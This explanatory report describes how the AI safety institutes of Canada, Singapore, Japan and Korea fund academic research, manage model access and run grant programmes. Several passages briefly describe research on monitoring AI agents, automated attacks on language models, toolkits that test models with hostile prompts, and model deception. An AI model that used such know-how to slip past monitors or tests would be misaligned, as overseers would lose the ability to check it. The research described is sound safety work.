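# How the AI Safety Institutes of Canada, Singapore, Japan and Korea Fund and Work with Academic Researchers

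## The four institutes and what outside researchers need from them

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Within about a year, Japan, Singapore, Canada and Korea had institutes too. These four do only part of their research in-house and rely on universities and public laboratories for much of the rest.

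Japan was the first of the four countries to set up an institute. Kishida Fumio, then prime minister, gave the instruction in December 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening the institute, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced the opening in February 2024 (*Launch of AI Safety Institute*, 2024). In May 2024, Singapore designated an existing national research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its institute (NTU, *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Canada's innovation minister launched the Canadian institute in November 2024 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Korea's opened the same month, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's list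 of its counterparts.

| Institute | Founding date | Host body | Parent ministry | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 14 February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) | METI and the Digital Agency | Joint government body with its secretariat inside a public agency |
| Singapore | 22 May 2024 (designation) | Digital Trust Centre, NTU | Ministry of Digital Development and Information, through a statutory board | University research centre with a government designation |
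| Canada | 12 November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | The same department | Office within a federal department |
| Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Ministry of Science and ICT | Unit of a state laboratory |

Twelve ministries and agencies and five public organisations take part in Japan's institute, and IPA houses only the secretariat, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート(AISI)概要と2024-25成果* (2026). The statutory board in the Singaporean row is the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which sets baseline policy and deals with foreign governments while the Digital Trust Centre does the technical work.

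CAISI can stand for either the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Here, "the Canadian institute" and "the US center" refer to these two bodies, and "the UK institute" refers to the AI Security Institute, which was the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Amounts are in the funder's own currency, with C$ for Canadian dollars, S$ for Singapore dollars and US$ for American dollars. Yen, won and pounds are written as words.

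### Why governments founded them

Part of the reason was a shortage of evidence. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union acknowledged the need for "a reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence" to inform policy on AI safety. All four countries signed that text, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which also commended public institutes for research, testing and guidance and announced an aim to form a network among them.

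The governments also had economic motives. Canada's minister argued that people who trust AI will adopt it and that adoption will raise productivity, as Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. The Japanese draft plan goes further, stating that part of the institute's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

The same plan roughly classifies national approaches. Britain and the United States build the ability to evaluate models inside government, while Singapore, Canada and Korea draw on open-source software and the research community. Japan wants to combine the two, with benchmarks from a public-private ecosystem and a government able to run its own evaluations. The classification is coarse, since the Canadian institute also runs projects that government directs, but it explains why academics matter so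 much to these four institutes. Japan's institute had 31 staff when the Cabinet Office made the classification, including people who also held posts elsewhere.

None of the four is primarily a regulator. The director of Korea's institute, Myuhng-Joo Kim, says it sees itself "not as a regulator but as a sherpa" in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The OECD lists the Canadian institute as an advisory body in its policy database entry *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). Singapore's case is less clear, because IMDA (2024) issues licences and calls itself a regulator, but the centre that does the testing belongs to a university. Japan's Cabinet Office wants the institute there to give technical support to government investigations under Article 16 of the country's AI Act, which would bring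 it closer to enforcement, as an adviser. This matters to researchers because it means the institutes work by agreement with AI developers.

### Five kinds of support

An institute can give an academic money, computing power, access to models, test data and methods, and a channel to government. A project may need all five, and they rarely come from the same office.

Budget figures can mislead because an institute pays out less than its full budget. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million for its institute. Of this, C$27 million goes to the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), the charity that runs the grant programme, and Hemmadi reported that part of CIFAR's share would subsidise staff scientists at three existing AI institutes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *About Us*, puts the Digital Trust Centre's grant at S$50 million, but not all of this is spending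 on AI safety. The grant began in October 2022, some twenty months before the centre became a safety institute, and it also pays for other work, such as the privacy technologies for data sharing that IMDA describes in *About Trust Technologies*.

Computing power matters because experiments on large models need many specialised chips for long periods, and a grant that covers a doctoral student's salary may not cover the chips as well. An institute can help only if it has computing power to share. The Cabinet Office conceded in its draft that foreign institutes had dedicated test systems and computing resources, while Japan's lacked the means to carry out its own evaluations. A supplementary budget of 8.8 billion yen is meant to help close that gap, among other purposes. Japanese academics can also turn to shared supercomputers at universities and national research institutions, whose AI computing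 power the government plans to expand at least tenfold by 2030, according to The Japan News' *Japan Govt Aims for 10-Fold Increase in Computing Power of Supercomputers* (2026). The education ministry is responsible for that plan, so a safety researcher in Japan may get money from one part of the state and computing time from another.

The institutes share test data and methods most freely. In September 2025 Japan's institute released an evaluation tool as open-source software, including the code and the data set, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). Anyone can download it without an application or a contract. Singapore has a similar open-source toolkit called Moonshot, which businesses can use to measure an application against set benchmarks and attack it with hostile prompts, as The Straits Times reported in *S'pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen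 AI safety*. But once test questions are public, developers may train on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then proves little. Unpublished test sets are therefore more useful to researchers, but institutes also have more reason to keep them private.

A channel to government is the one thing researchers need that a university cannot buy. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a widely used model wants the finding to reach officials who can act on it. The Korea AI Safety Institute outlines such a channel in *Collaboration*. Its consortium of companies, universities and research institutes sends information and technical advice to government and receives policy direction in return. That direction may be less welcome to academics who prefer to choose their own questions. In Singapore, the arrangement can be as narrow as a single study. IMDA is working with FAR.AI, an American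 research non-profit, to study how persuasive chatbots are. In *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), an IMDA director tied the work to evidence-based policymaking.

### Levels of model access

Access to a model can mean anything from typing a question to examining the model's internals. This section distinguishes five levels, each of which lets researchers study at least one question they couldn't study at the level below.

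The lowest level of access is the public chat window or the paid interface, which lets a researcher's own program send thousands of questions. A researcher with an ordinary account can test whether a model refuses a dangerous request as reliably in Korean or Malay as in English. Reading the developer's documentation would not settle that. Singapore's institute has made failures that appear only outside English one of its two main areas of testing.

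The next level of access is an interface with higher limits or fewer safeguards. Developers cap the number of requests a customer can make and place filters around the model. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model could write a working cyberattack for someone who had got past those filters. If the public interface returns a refusal, the researcher cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill. With the filters off, the researcher can find out. Higher limits help researchers detect rare failures. If a model misbehaves once in 100,000 requests, a tester needs about 300,000 independent requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once, because the chance of missing it every time is (1 − 1/100,000) raised to the power of the number of requests.

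Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on one's own examples. The developer can offer it through an interface without releasing the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour). Researchers can use it to test whether further training on harmless specialist material, such as hospital notes, weakens a model's refusals. They can't test this at the level below, where the parameters stay fixed. Hospitals and banks want models with specialist knowledge, and the Digital Trust Centre's *About us* lists fine-tuning for that purpose among its research topics.

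The developer of an open-weight model has published its parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model, change it and examine its internal workings. The Digital Trust Centre's list also includes machine unlearning, which means training a model to remove specific knowledge, such as how to produce a toxin. Traces of that knowledge may remain inside the model even when its answers no longer show any. A researcher with the weights can look for these traces in the calculations that produce the answers, while a fine-tuning interface returns only the answers themselves.

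The last level is the unreleased model. At this level, researchers ask whether the model poses a danger that its developer should fix before the public can use it. Once the weights are open, it is too late for that, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. In April 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in all major operating systems and web browsers. It limited the model to a selected group of firms, as The Straits Times reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. Academics outside that group had no way to check the model's reported abilities.

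These levels are ordered more by how scarce the access is than by how deep it goes. An institute that tests an unreleased model through an interface may see less of that model's inner workings than a student sees of an open-weight model running on a university server. But the student can study only models whose developers have published the weights.

### Why an institute's access stops at the institute

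A government institute may examine a model before release while the researchers it funds have only an ordinary paid account. A research grant alone does not close that gap, because a developer's agreement applies only to those who sign it. Japan's institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists its main contents as sharing information on evaluation, developing tools and benchmarks, and exchanging views on where the technology is going. The list does not include access for universities or access to unreleased models for the institute. Korea's institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI in June 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU*. In Singapore, the digital ministry signed an agreement with Anthropic that covers model evaluation, as CNA reported in *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government*,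 so even the university centre that does the institute's technical work is not a party to it.

Confidentiality is the most common obstacle. A developer that shows an unfinished model to outsiders exposes trade secrets and weaknesses it has not yet fixed, so it has good reason to demand secrecy. Civil servants can accept such terms, but academics need to publish, and a doctoral student who cannot describe the model or report the result has little to submit.

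Security clearance is a harder barrier because developers cannot waive it. Japan's Cabinet Office intends to use the country's clearance system to control information as the institute takes on more security work. In Canada, the government-led research stream, under the National Research Council, "will likely include classified projects", according to *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota, 2024). The CIFAR stream is the one open to university laboratories. In an October 2026 statement, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted as *Great Britain*, the British and Canadian governments agreed to pass sensitive reporting on AI through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. A CIFAR grant does not give researchers access to those channels.

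Even the institutes need developers' consent to test their models. Eight large developers agreed at Bletchley Park to let the UK institute check their models before launch, but Hemmadi reported a year later that the institute had had difficulty getting access. By September 2026 more than twenty national leaders, including the prime ministers of Singapore and Canada, were calling for mandatory testing before release and "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This suggests that their institutes did not already have a right to such access. Two months later ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to permit some independent testing, but Google and Meta did not join and nobody had settled how to enforce the promise, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international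 declaration on AI safety and security*.

A foreign government can also block access to a model. The United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June 2026, and Ha Jung-woo, a senior AI adviser to Korea's president, warned that August that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Even with a willing developer and a signed agreement, an institute in Seoul or Singapore could lose access to a model, and any academics who used the model through the institute would lose access too.

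## Canada: research grants awarded through CIFAR

Canada funds outside AI safety researchers mainly through CIFAR. The government gives CIFAR a fixed sum, CIFAR invites proposals, and a council of experts helps it choose among them. By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced 24 awards totaling about a sixth of that sum.

### From the federal budget to CIFAR

The 2024 budget gave the Canadian institute C$50 million over five years. CIFAR receives its C$27 million under a contribution agreement, which has more conditions than an ordinary federal grant because the recipient has to account for how it spends the money. The agreement runs from 8 November 2024, four days before the minister launched the institute, to 31 March 2029, according to the federal grant record published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

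The record also lists what the department expects in return. CIFAR's programme should produce new knowledge, skills and infrastructure, bring universities, companies and public bodies together, and give policymakers findings they can use. It should also train researchers and keep them in the field. None of these goals has a numerical target, so readers can't tell from the record whether CIFAR is ahead of or behind schedule.

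CIFAR already had the contacts it needed to award the grants. It has been the government's partner in the national AI strategy since 2017 (CIFAR, 2024), and it works with Canada's three national AI institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

The National Research Council (NRC), the federal government's own research organisation, runs the institute's other research stream under a separate memorandum. The government sets the research questions in this stream, whereas researchers propose them in CIFAR's. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, the NRC stream had begun 13 projects, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, making robots safe and studying the risks of autonomous AI agents. Canada's joint tests with other countries' institutes are also part of the government-directed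 work, according to the department's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

Some of the NRC's projects have outside partners, so a university laboratory could work in both the CIFAR and NRC streams, but it can't expect the same freedom to publish in both. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reported that the directors of CIFAR's programme promised its work would generally be public and open-source. The NRC stream, however, may include classified work.

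### How CIFAR chooses projects

The programme's directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Catherine Régis, a health-law scholar at the Université de Montréal. They sit on a Research Council with nine other members, most of them from the three national institutes, the NRC and the University of British Columbia. CIFAR says the council meets monthly by video call and advises it on running the programme.

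Most of the awards are Catalyst Projects, which are small grants for new and risky ideas. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) sets out the rules for the second round. Applications opened on 3 October 2025 and closed six weeks later. Professors at Canadian universities could apply alone or in pairs, and the lead applicant had to work in the social sciences or humanities. Applicants sent a project description of up to seven pages, a budget and, if they needed computing power, a plan for getting it.

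The council and external experts then scored each proposal. Potential impact on society counted for 35 per cent of the score, originality for 25 per cent, the applicants' research record and the project's feasibility for 15 per cent each, and the mix of disciplines on the team for 10 per cent. A newcomer could therefore outscore an established laboratory by proposing more useful and original work. CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but announced eight on 28 March 2026, three days before the deadline for starting work.

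A team can spend its grant on salaries, equipment, travel and similar costs, but no more than 20 per cent of it on computing power. The largest award is C$70,000 a year, so a team can spend at most C$14,000 a year on computing. That is enough to send a great many questions to a commercial chatbot, but it would cover little of the cost of training a large model. The call offers no special access to models, so a team that needs more than a paid account has to arrange it with the developer.

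Papernot had already warned about computing power in February 2025, when he told a webinar that the federal government's C$2 billion commitment "is really just keeping us afloat", according to Lowey. He also suggested that research could make outside checks on models cheaper, for example by using cryptography to shift the cost of testing from regulators and the public to the developer.

Each team must send CIFAR a report after the first year and another within 45 days of finishing. It also presents its findings to the council by video and attends the programme's annual meeting, with travel costs paid by CIFAR.

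The first winners came from the same institutes as much of the council. According to the affiliations CIFAR published, all ten projects of June 2025 had at least one leader at Mila, Vector or Amii. This overlap is weak evidence of favouritism, because so many of Canada's AI specialists belong to those institutes, but it did mean that a small community was largely judging itself. The second call reached well beyond that community. Only three of the eight projects of March 2026 had a member at one of the three institutes.

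### The awards so far

CIFAR also funds Solution Networks, larger teams that build a tool for a particular problem. In addition, it funds Canadian projects within the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK institute leads.

| Announced | Type of award | Projects | Money for each project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Catalyst Projects | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | C$1 million |
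| November 2025 | Solution Networks | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | C$1.4 million |
| February 2026 | Alignment Project | 4 | C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year | C$660,000 for the first year |
| March 2026 | Catalyst Projects | 8 | Up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years | Over C$1 million |

Each of the ten projects from June 2025 could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). Two salaries of C$50,000 would use up a grant. The projects from March 2026 receive less per year but can run for twice as long, which gives teams more time to do a study and write it up.

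The two Solution Networks receive C$700,000 each, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025). The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, co-funds one of them. Some of that network's money may therefore come from outside the C$27 million.

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) gives CIFAR's own total for its 2025 awards as C$2.4 million for 12 projects. The grants to the ten Catalyst Projects and two networks add up to exactly that total. The networks' grants cover two years, so CIFAR had probably not paid out the full amount by the end of 2025.

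*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four awards of C$165,000 each in February 2026, a total of C$660,000. The C$1 million in the headline is a ceiling. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) reported that the Canadian institute promised "up to $1 million" through CIFAR when the call for proposals opened in August 2025. The remaining C$340,000 would pay for a second year for two of the four projects. A second year for all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, C$320,000 above the ceiling.

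The money supports researchers in Canada, although BetaKit's headline, *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*, could suggest otherwise. The four teams also receive computing power and expert support, neither of which the Catalyst call offers.

The eight projects of March 2026 share a little over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). Eight awards at the maximum of C$140,000 would total C$1.12 million, so the average award must be close to the maximum.

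The 24 awards total about C$4.1 million counting only the first year of the Alignment Project awards, or up to C$4.5 million counting the whole C$1 million. That is 15 to 17 per cent of the C$27 million. By December 2026 nearly half of the agreement's term had passed. If CIFAR means to spend most of the money on research grants, it will have to award them much faster.

Not all of the remaining C$22.5 million or so of CIFAR's share is available for new projects. Hemmadi reported in 2024 that part of the share was to subsidise staff scientists at the three national institutes, and the programme also has its own running costs. CIFAR's announcements don't give a breakdown, so academics can't tell how much is left to compete for.

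CIFAR has also invited teams to propose more Solution Networks. Teams had until 21 April 2026 to express interest, and CIFAR planned to choose up to three, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*. They could work on either AI-generated content or AI safety in poorer countries, and each team needed at least one member from a national AI institute. In June 2026, the latest update on CIFAR's Solution Networks page was still about the November 2025 awards.

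### What the teams are building

The one-year grants awarded in June 2025 ran until about mid-2026. CIFAR wrote its project descriptions before then, so they cover aims and methods more than findings.

CIPHER, one of the ten, is a tool for detecting foreign interference in politics. Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are developing the tool, which is designed to combine AI that handles several kinds of media with the judgement of human experts. They plan to distribute it through an international network of civil society organisations.

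The human experts matter because a tool that catches most foreign campaign posts can still flag many more innocent ones. Suppose that one post in 1,000 belongs to a foreign campaign, and that a tool catches 90 per cent of such posts but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 posts, it would flag 90 real cases and 999 innocent ones. Without people to check the results, the organisations would mostly be accusing ordinary users. CIPHER's usefulness will depend on its real error rates, which neither Brooks nor Davidson gives.

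Davidson also lists two projects at the national institutes among the programme's 2025 achievements. The Vector Institute tested 11 leading AI models for reliability and accuracy, to help judge whether they are safe to use where mistakes have serious consequences. Mila's AI Safety Studio studies companion chatbots and develops safeguards for vulnerable users. Davidson calls the Vector study a landmark but doesn't report how the models scored.

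Neither the Vector study nor the studio is among the 12 projects that CIFAR announced in 2025. Both may instead be part of the national institutes' work as partners in the programme. Amii, another partner, set up a five-person team in 2025 (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026, *Amii Trust & Safety*). If CIFAR funds such work, part of the C$27 million reaches researchers without an open competition.

Several of the other projects from June 2025 aim to keep AI systems under control. Yoshua Bengio, who founded Mila, is using generative flow networks, which learn to propose many possible explanations for something, offering the more plausible ones more often. He wants to use them to uncover the hidden reasons behind an AI system's output and eventually to monitor AI agents as they work. Sheila McIlraith at the University of Toronto is working on ways to turn documents such as training manuals into formal rules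 that people can read and an agent must follow.

Gauthier Gidel at the Université de Montréal is automating the search for weaknesses in language models. He is adapting attacks on image-recognition systems, in which a computer makes many small changes to a picture until the system misreads it. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist in Toronto, is designing protections for laboratories where experiments run autonomously. The protections include a recorder like an aircraft's black box and a digital copy of the laboratory for monitoring conditions.

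The four Alignment Project awards are more mathematical. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta wants to estimate the probability of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. In importance sampling, a standard statistical tool for such problems, the tester picks the inputs most likely to cause a failure, then corrects the result for how rarely those inputs occur in normal use. This needs far fewer requests than waiting for a failure to occur by chance, so it could help academics who can't afford hundreds of thousands of requests.

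Her colleague Linglong Kong is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release, or whether developers need more basic safeguards. In Toronto, Zhijing Jin is using game theory to look for guarantees that hold when several AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, will generate artificial data from particle physics. Because he knows which quantities produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned them or has only found a pattern that happens to fit.

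The two Solution Networks have more practical aims. One is for the courts, where a party may submit a fake video as evidence or a document that cites material a chatbot made up. The team plans to spend two years building a free, open-source tool for judges, lawyers and people without lawyers, because existing commercial tools are opaque and largely unreliable, according to CFJC Today's *Real or fake?* (2025). The tool should also indicate when a result is uncertain, because a wrong answer presented as certain could send somebody to prison.

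Maura Grossman, who directs the network with Ebrahim Bagheri, has also worked on the legal side of the problem with Paul Grimm, a former American judge. They distinguish between evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system and evidence whose origin the parties dispute, according to Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. For the first kind, the court has to decide whether the system was reliable. If the parties dispute whether a video is genuine, the court first has to decide whether it is a fake, and a detection tool could help with that.

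The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as offensive, so automated moderation may censor ordinary remarks. Researchers in Canada and Nigeria plan to build the first tests of bias and safety for Pidgin, with volunteers in Nigeria checking the data and the models. The tests will be free for developers to use.

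### Which risks to study first

In February 2025 Papernot and Régis announced that the programme would start with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, discrimination and loss of privacy, and leave for later the possibility that an AI far more intelligent than humans might threaten humanity's survival. CIFAR had promised at the launch to cover both short-term and long-term risks, so this was a decision about which to address first. Papernot and Régis also excluded the environmental effects of AI, to concentrate a small budget on safety.

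There are good reasons for that order. People already use AI to make deepfakes, and researchers can already measure how well a detector works on them. A C$100,000 grant can pay for such a study. Régis pointed to Canada's inquiry into foreign interference, which had warned that AI could lead to increasing disinformation. She also argued, much as the government had when it founded the institute, that people would not adopt AI unless they thought it was safe.

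The main reason not to put off the subject is that time may be short. CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026) reported a claim made in September 2026 by Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If they are right, CIFAR's agreement, which runs until March 2029, covers most of the time left for research that could prevent this, and a delay of even two years would be a serious mistake.

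Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to the numbers in such warnings. He told a conference that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is a gut feeling that people present as a measurement. That is a fair criticism of the figure, but it does not show that the danger is small. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, was asked on the same panel whether AI posed an existential risk, and replied that the government took all the risks seriously.

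The awards were broader than the directors' first priorities. Bengio's and McIlraith's projects and several of the Alignment Project awards concern the control of autonomous systems. The two kinds of risk also overlap. For example, Gidel's automated attacks could reveal that a model helps with fraud today and that a later one helps with something far worse.

CIFAR also reserved the Catalyst Projects of March 2026 for teams led by social scientists and humanities scholars. It argued in its call that AI is already part of society, and that making it safe takes knowledge of institutions, history and moral reasoning as well as computer science. The call still concerned the most advanced models. For example, CIFAR asked what lessons the history of nuclear power and aviation offers for governing them.

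Some of the resulting projects address questions that researchers can't answer by examining a model. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at the University of Toronto will study whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive as people get used to it. Earlier research mostly tested a single conversation. Sevi and Mekik will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times and compare those who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with those who talk to it once. They will also test whether the chatbot is more persuasive when it uses what people told it earlier.

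Michael Inzlicht, also in Toronto, is studying chatbots that express sympathy to patients. He will use signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad and, separately, how willing they are to accept any advice. A sympathetic chatbot might make people more willing to accept advice without making them better at judging it. They would then accept more bad advice, even though they felt better cared for.

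A team at Waterloo and Cornell wants to let communities decide how a model should behave. One technique it will use is quadratic voting, which can show how strongly people feel, unlike an ordinary ballot. The number of credits a person needs is the square of the number of votes they cast on a question. One vote takes one credit and three votes take nine, so people save their credits for the questions they care about most.

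The last project also shows the limits of social science alone, because voting can establish what a community wants from a model but can't make the model comply. That is a technical problem, and Papernot has pointed out that even developers understand little about how general-purpose models work. CIFAR was also funding technical research, having announced the four Alignment Project awards only five weeks earlier, which weakens the objection that money spent on the voting system is not available for that problem.

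The next Solution Networks will continue in the same direction. CIFAR has ruled out proposals that offer only a technical solution or mainly aim to advance a field of study, so researchers who want to work on the theory of AI safety will have to apply to other calls.

Social science also suits the access to AI models that Canadian academics have. An experiment on persuasion needs many participants, but researchers can often run it with an ordinary chatbot account.

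### Where the next C$50 million will go

On 4 June 2026 the government published a new national AI strategy with another C$50 million for the Canadian institute. According to Mondaq, the money is to support technical research, model evaluations and monitoring of new risks. Neither Mondaq nor *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) gives a split between the institute's own work and research outside government. If the government kept the 2024 proportions, C$27 million would again go to CIFAR. But evaluations and monitoring are closer to the work of the government-directed stream, so academics may get a smaller share this time.

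Academic researchers may gain more from the government's promise, in the same strategy, to fund about 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which are research posts at universities. Each of the ten Catalyst Projects of June 2025 included at least one chair holder. The new chair holders won't have to work on safety, but they will add to the group that has supplied many of the programme's researchers.

Canada's largest recent investment in AI safety research is outside CIFAR's programme. In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded to develop AI that can monitor other AI systems. Canada's share is C$150 million, according to Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*, more than five times what CIFAR receives for its whole programme. LawZero will use the money to hire researchers and secure its own computing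 infrastructure in Canada, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Bengio's earlier Catalyst grant for related work at Mila was C$100,000.

In December 2026 Solomon announced C$2 million for the Canadian institute to study defences against cyberattacks, including attacks that use AI. This is almost half the total of CIFAR's awards up to March. Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026) does not specify whether the money is part of the C$50 million or whether university researchers will be able to apply for it.

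## Singapore: an institute housed in a university research centre

Some academics in Singapore work inside the safety institute, because it is part of Nanyang Technological University's Digital Trust Centre. Researchers elsewhere in Singapore have been able to apply to the centre for grants of up to S$2 million, whereas Canadian academics apply to a charity for their safety grants. More than half of the centre's awards have gone to projects on subjects other than AI safety.

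### From digital trust to AI safety

Josephine Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced the centre on 1 June 2022. IMDA and the National Research Foundation (NRF), the government's research funder, committed S$50 million, according to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022). The grant began that October and runs for five years.

IMDA announced the centre's funding as S$50 million, worth about US$36 million at the time. Some reports, including Digital Watch's *NTU to set up US$50m centre to advance digital trust technologies*, wrongly give the amount in US dollars.

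iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies* explained that the centre's original subject was "trust technologies", meaning tools that improve qualities such as a system's privacy, accountability, fairness or safety. The centre divides the subject into four areas. "Trusted analysis" means learning from data without exposing it, so that several hospitals, for example, could study their patients' records together while each kept its own. "Trusted identity" covers digital proof of who somebody is. "Trusted compute" means making sure that a distant computer has done a calculation correctly and kept the data safe. "Trusted accreditation" covers ways of checking whether a product deserves trust, including AI testing.

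AI was therefore one part of the plan from the start. IMDA says that when it made the centre the national safety institute in May 2024, it added research on how to design models safely and on the risks of AI-generated content. The institute has since begun to study social effects too, such as emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting it think for them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute still lists the 2022 grant as the centre's funding and mentions no additional money for the new role.

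### Who decides what

IMDA has the most influence over the arrangement. It chose NTU to set up the centre, according to AppliedHE, a higher-education news site. Two years later, it chose the centre to be the institute. It also sets policy and represents the institute abroad. NRF shares the cost, but the institute lists no other role for NRF when it describes who does what.

NTU hosts the centre, and Lam Kwok Yan, a professor there, directs it. Lam's plan for the money, as the Digital Trust Centre describes it, has three parts, none of which mentions AI safety. The centre would train researchers and engineers, fund research at universities and public laboratories, and use its own engineers and a second grant call to help companies adopt the technology.

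Academics take project ideas to the centre, while developers with a model to offer deal with IMDA or the digital ministry. The centre's researchers therefore don't have to negotiate with companies and foreign governments, but they also don't control the agreements they would need for access to unreleased models.

It is less clear who makes the final decision on grants. Applicants email their proposals to the centre. The timetable for the 2024 call allowed two months for evaluation and, after a month's gap, three months for an "approval process", so somebody other than the evaluators probably had to approve the awards. The centre's summary of the call doesn't identify the evaluators or whoever approved the awards.

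### The two grant calls

The Digital Trust Centre has run one call for research and one for joint work with companies. Its *Research Grant Call* gives the terms for research, and its *Innovation Grant Call* gives the terms for joint work.

| | Research Grant Call | Innovation Grant Call |
|---|---|---|
| Open for applications | 30 June to 30 August 2023 | 17 June to 19 August 2024 |
| Who could apply | Universities and research institutes in Singapore | The same, together with a company present in Singapore |
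| Largest award | S$2 million | S$1 million |
| Length | Up to three years | 12 months |
| Planned start | December 2023 | Mid-February 2025 |

The calls use the official term "Institutes of Higher Learning". In a separate call for research on AI governance, the national AI programme AI Singapore (2023) applied this term to NTU, the National University of Singapore (NUS), Singapore Management University (SMU) and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, among others. The research institutes that have won awards all belong to the Agency for Science, Technology and Research (A*STAR), a government body with its own laboratories.

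The centre's research call sought work on four weaknesses of AI models: invented facts, unfair decisions, results that nobody can explain, and failure under unusual conditions or attack. It defined a fair system partly as one that makes the same decision when a personal attribute changes. A researcher can test this, for example, by giving a model pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and counting how often its decisions differ. Most of the other topics were about privacy and secure computing, including homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it but is still too slow for many uses.

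Applicants had to explain how their project fitted the centre's objectives, what was new about it, how industry might use it, how it would benefit digital trust and why it mattered to Singapore. The centre's summary doesn't include weights for these criteria, whereas CIFAR published a percentage for each of its criteria. The emphasis on industry would have made purely theoretical work hard to fund, such as some of the mathematical projects that Canada supports through the Alignment Project.

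The innovation call opened less than four weeks after the centre became the safety institute, and its topics were closer to the new role. For the first time they included "frontier AI risks of societal harms and public safety", with harmful content, disinformation and value alignment (making a model act on human values) as examples. But every proposal still needed a company partner and a practical problem to solve, so a laboratory that wanted to study whether a model could deceive its testers would first have had to find a company that could use the results.

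The grant money went only to the universities and research institutes, and it could not pay for research scholarships, such as one for a doctoral student. The company had to contribute staff, and it could add equipment, data or cash. Ownership of the results depended on how much cash the company put in. Ownership matters more for safety research than for most product development, because a company that owns a method of finding flaws in AI models may keep it from competitors, and outside researchers then can't use or check it.

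Winning teams could also ask for help from the centre's engineers, who have skills in areas such as cloud computing and privacy technology, and for access to "sandboxes", which are secure virtual computing environments for trying out software and data. Canada's Catalyst call offered neither. However, the centre provides both only when it has spare capacity, and it doesn't specify how many chips or hours of computing a team could expect, so an academic planning to train a large model couldn't rely on this help.

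### What a S$2 million award pays for

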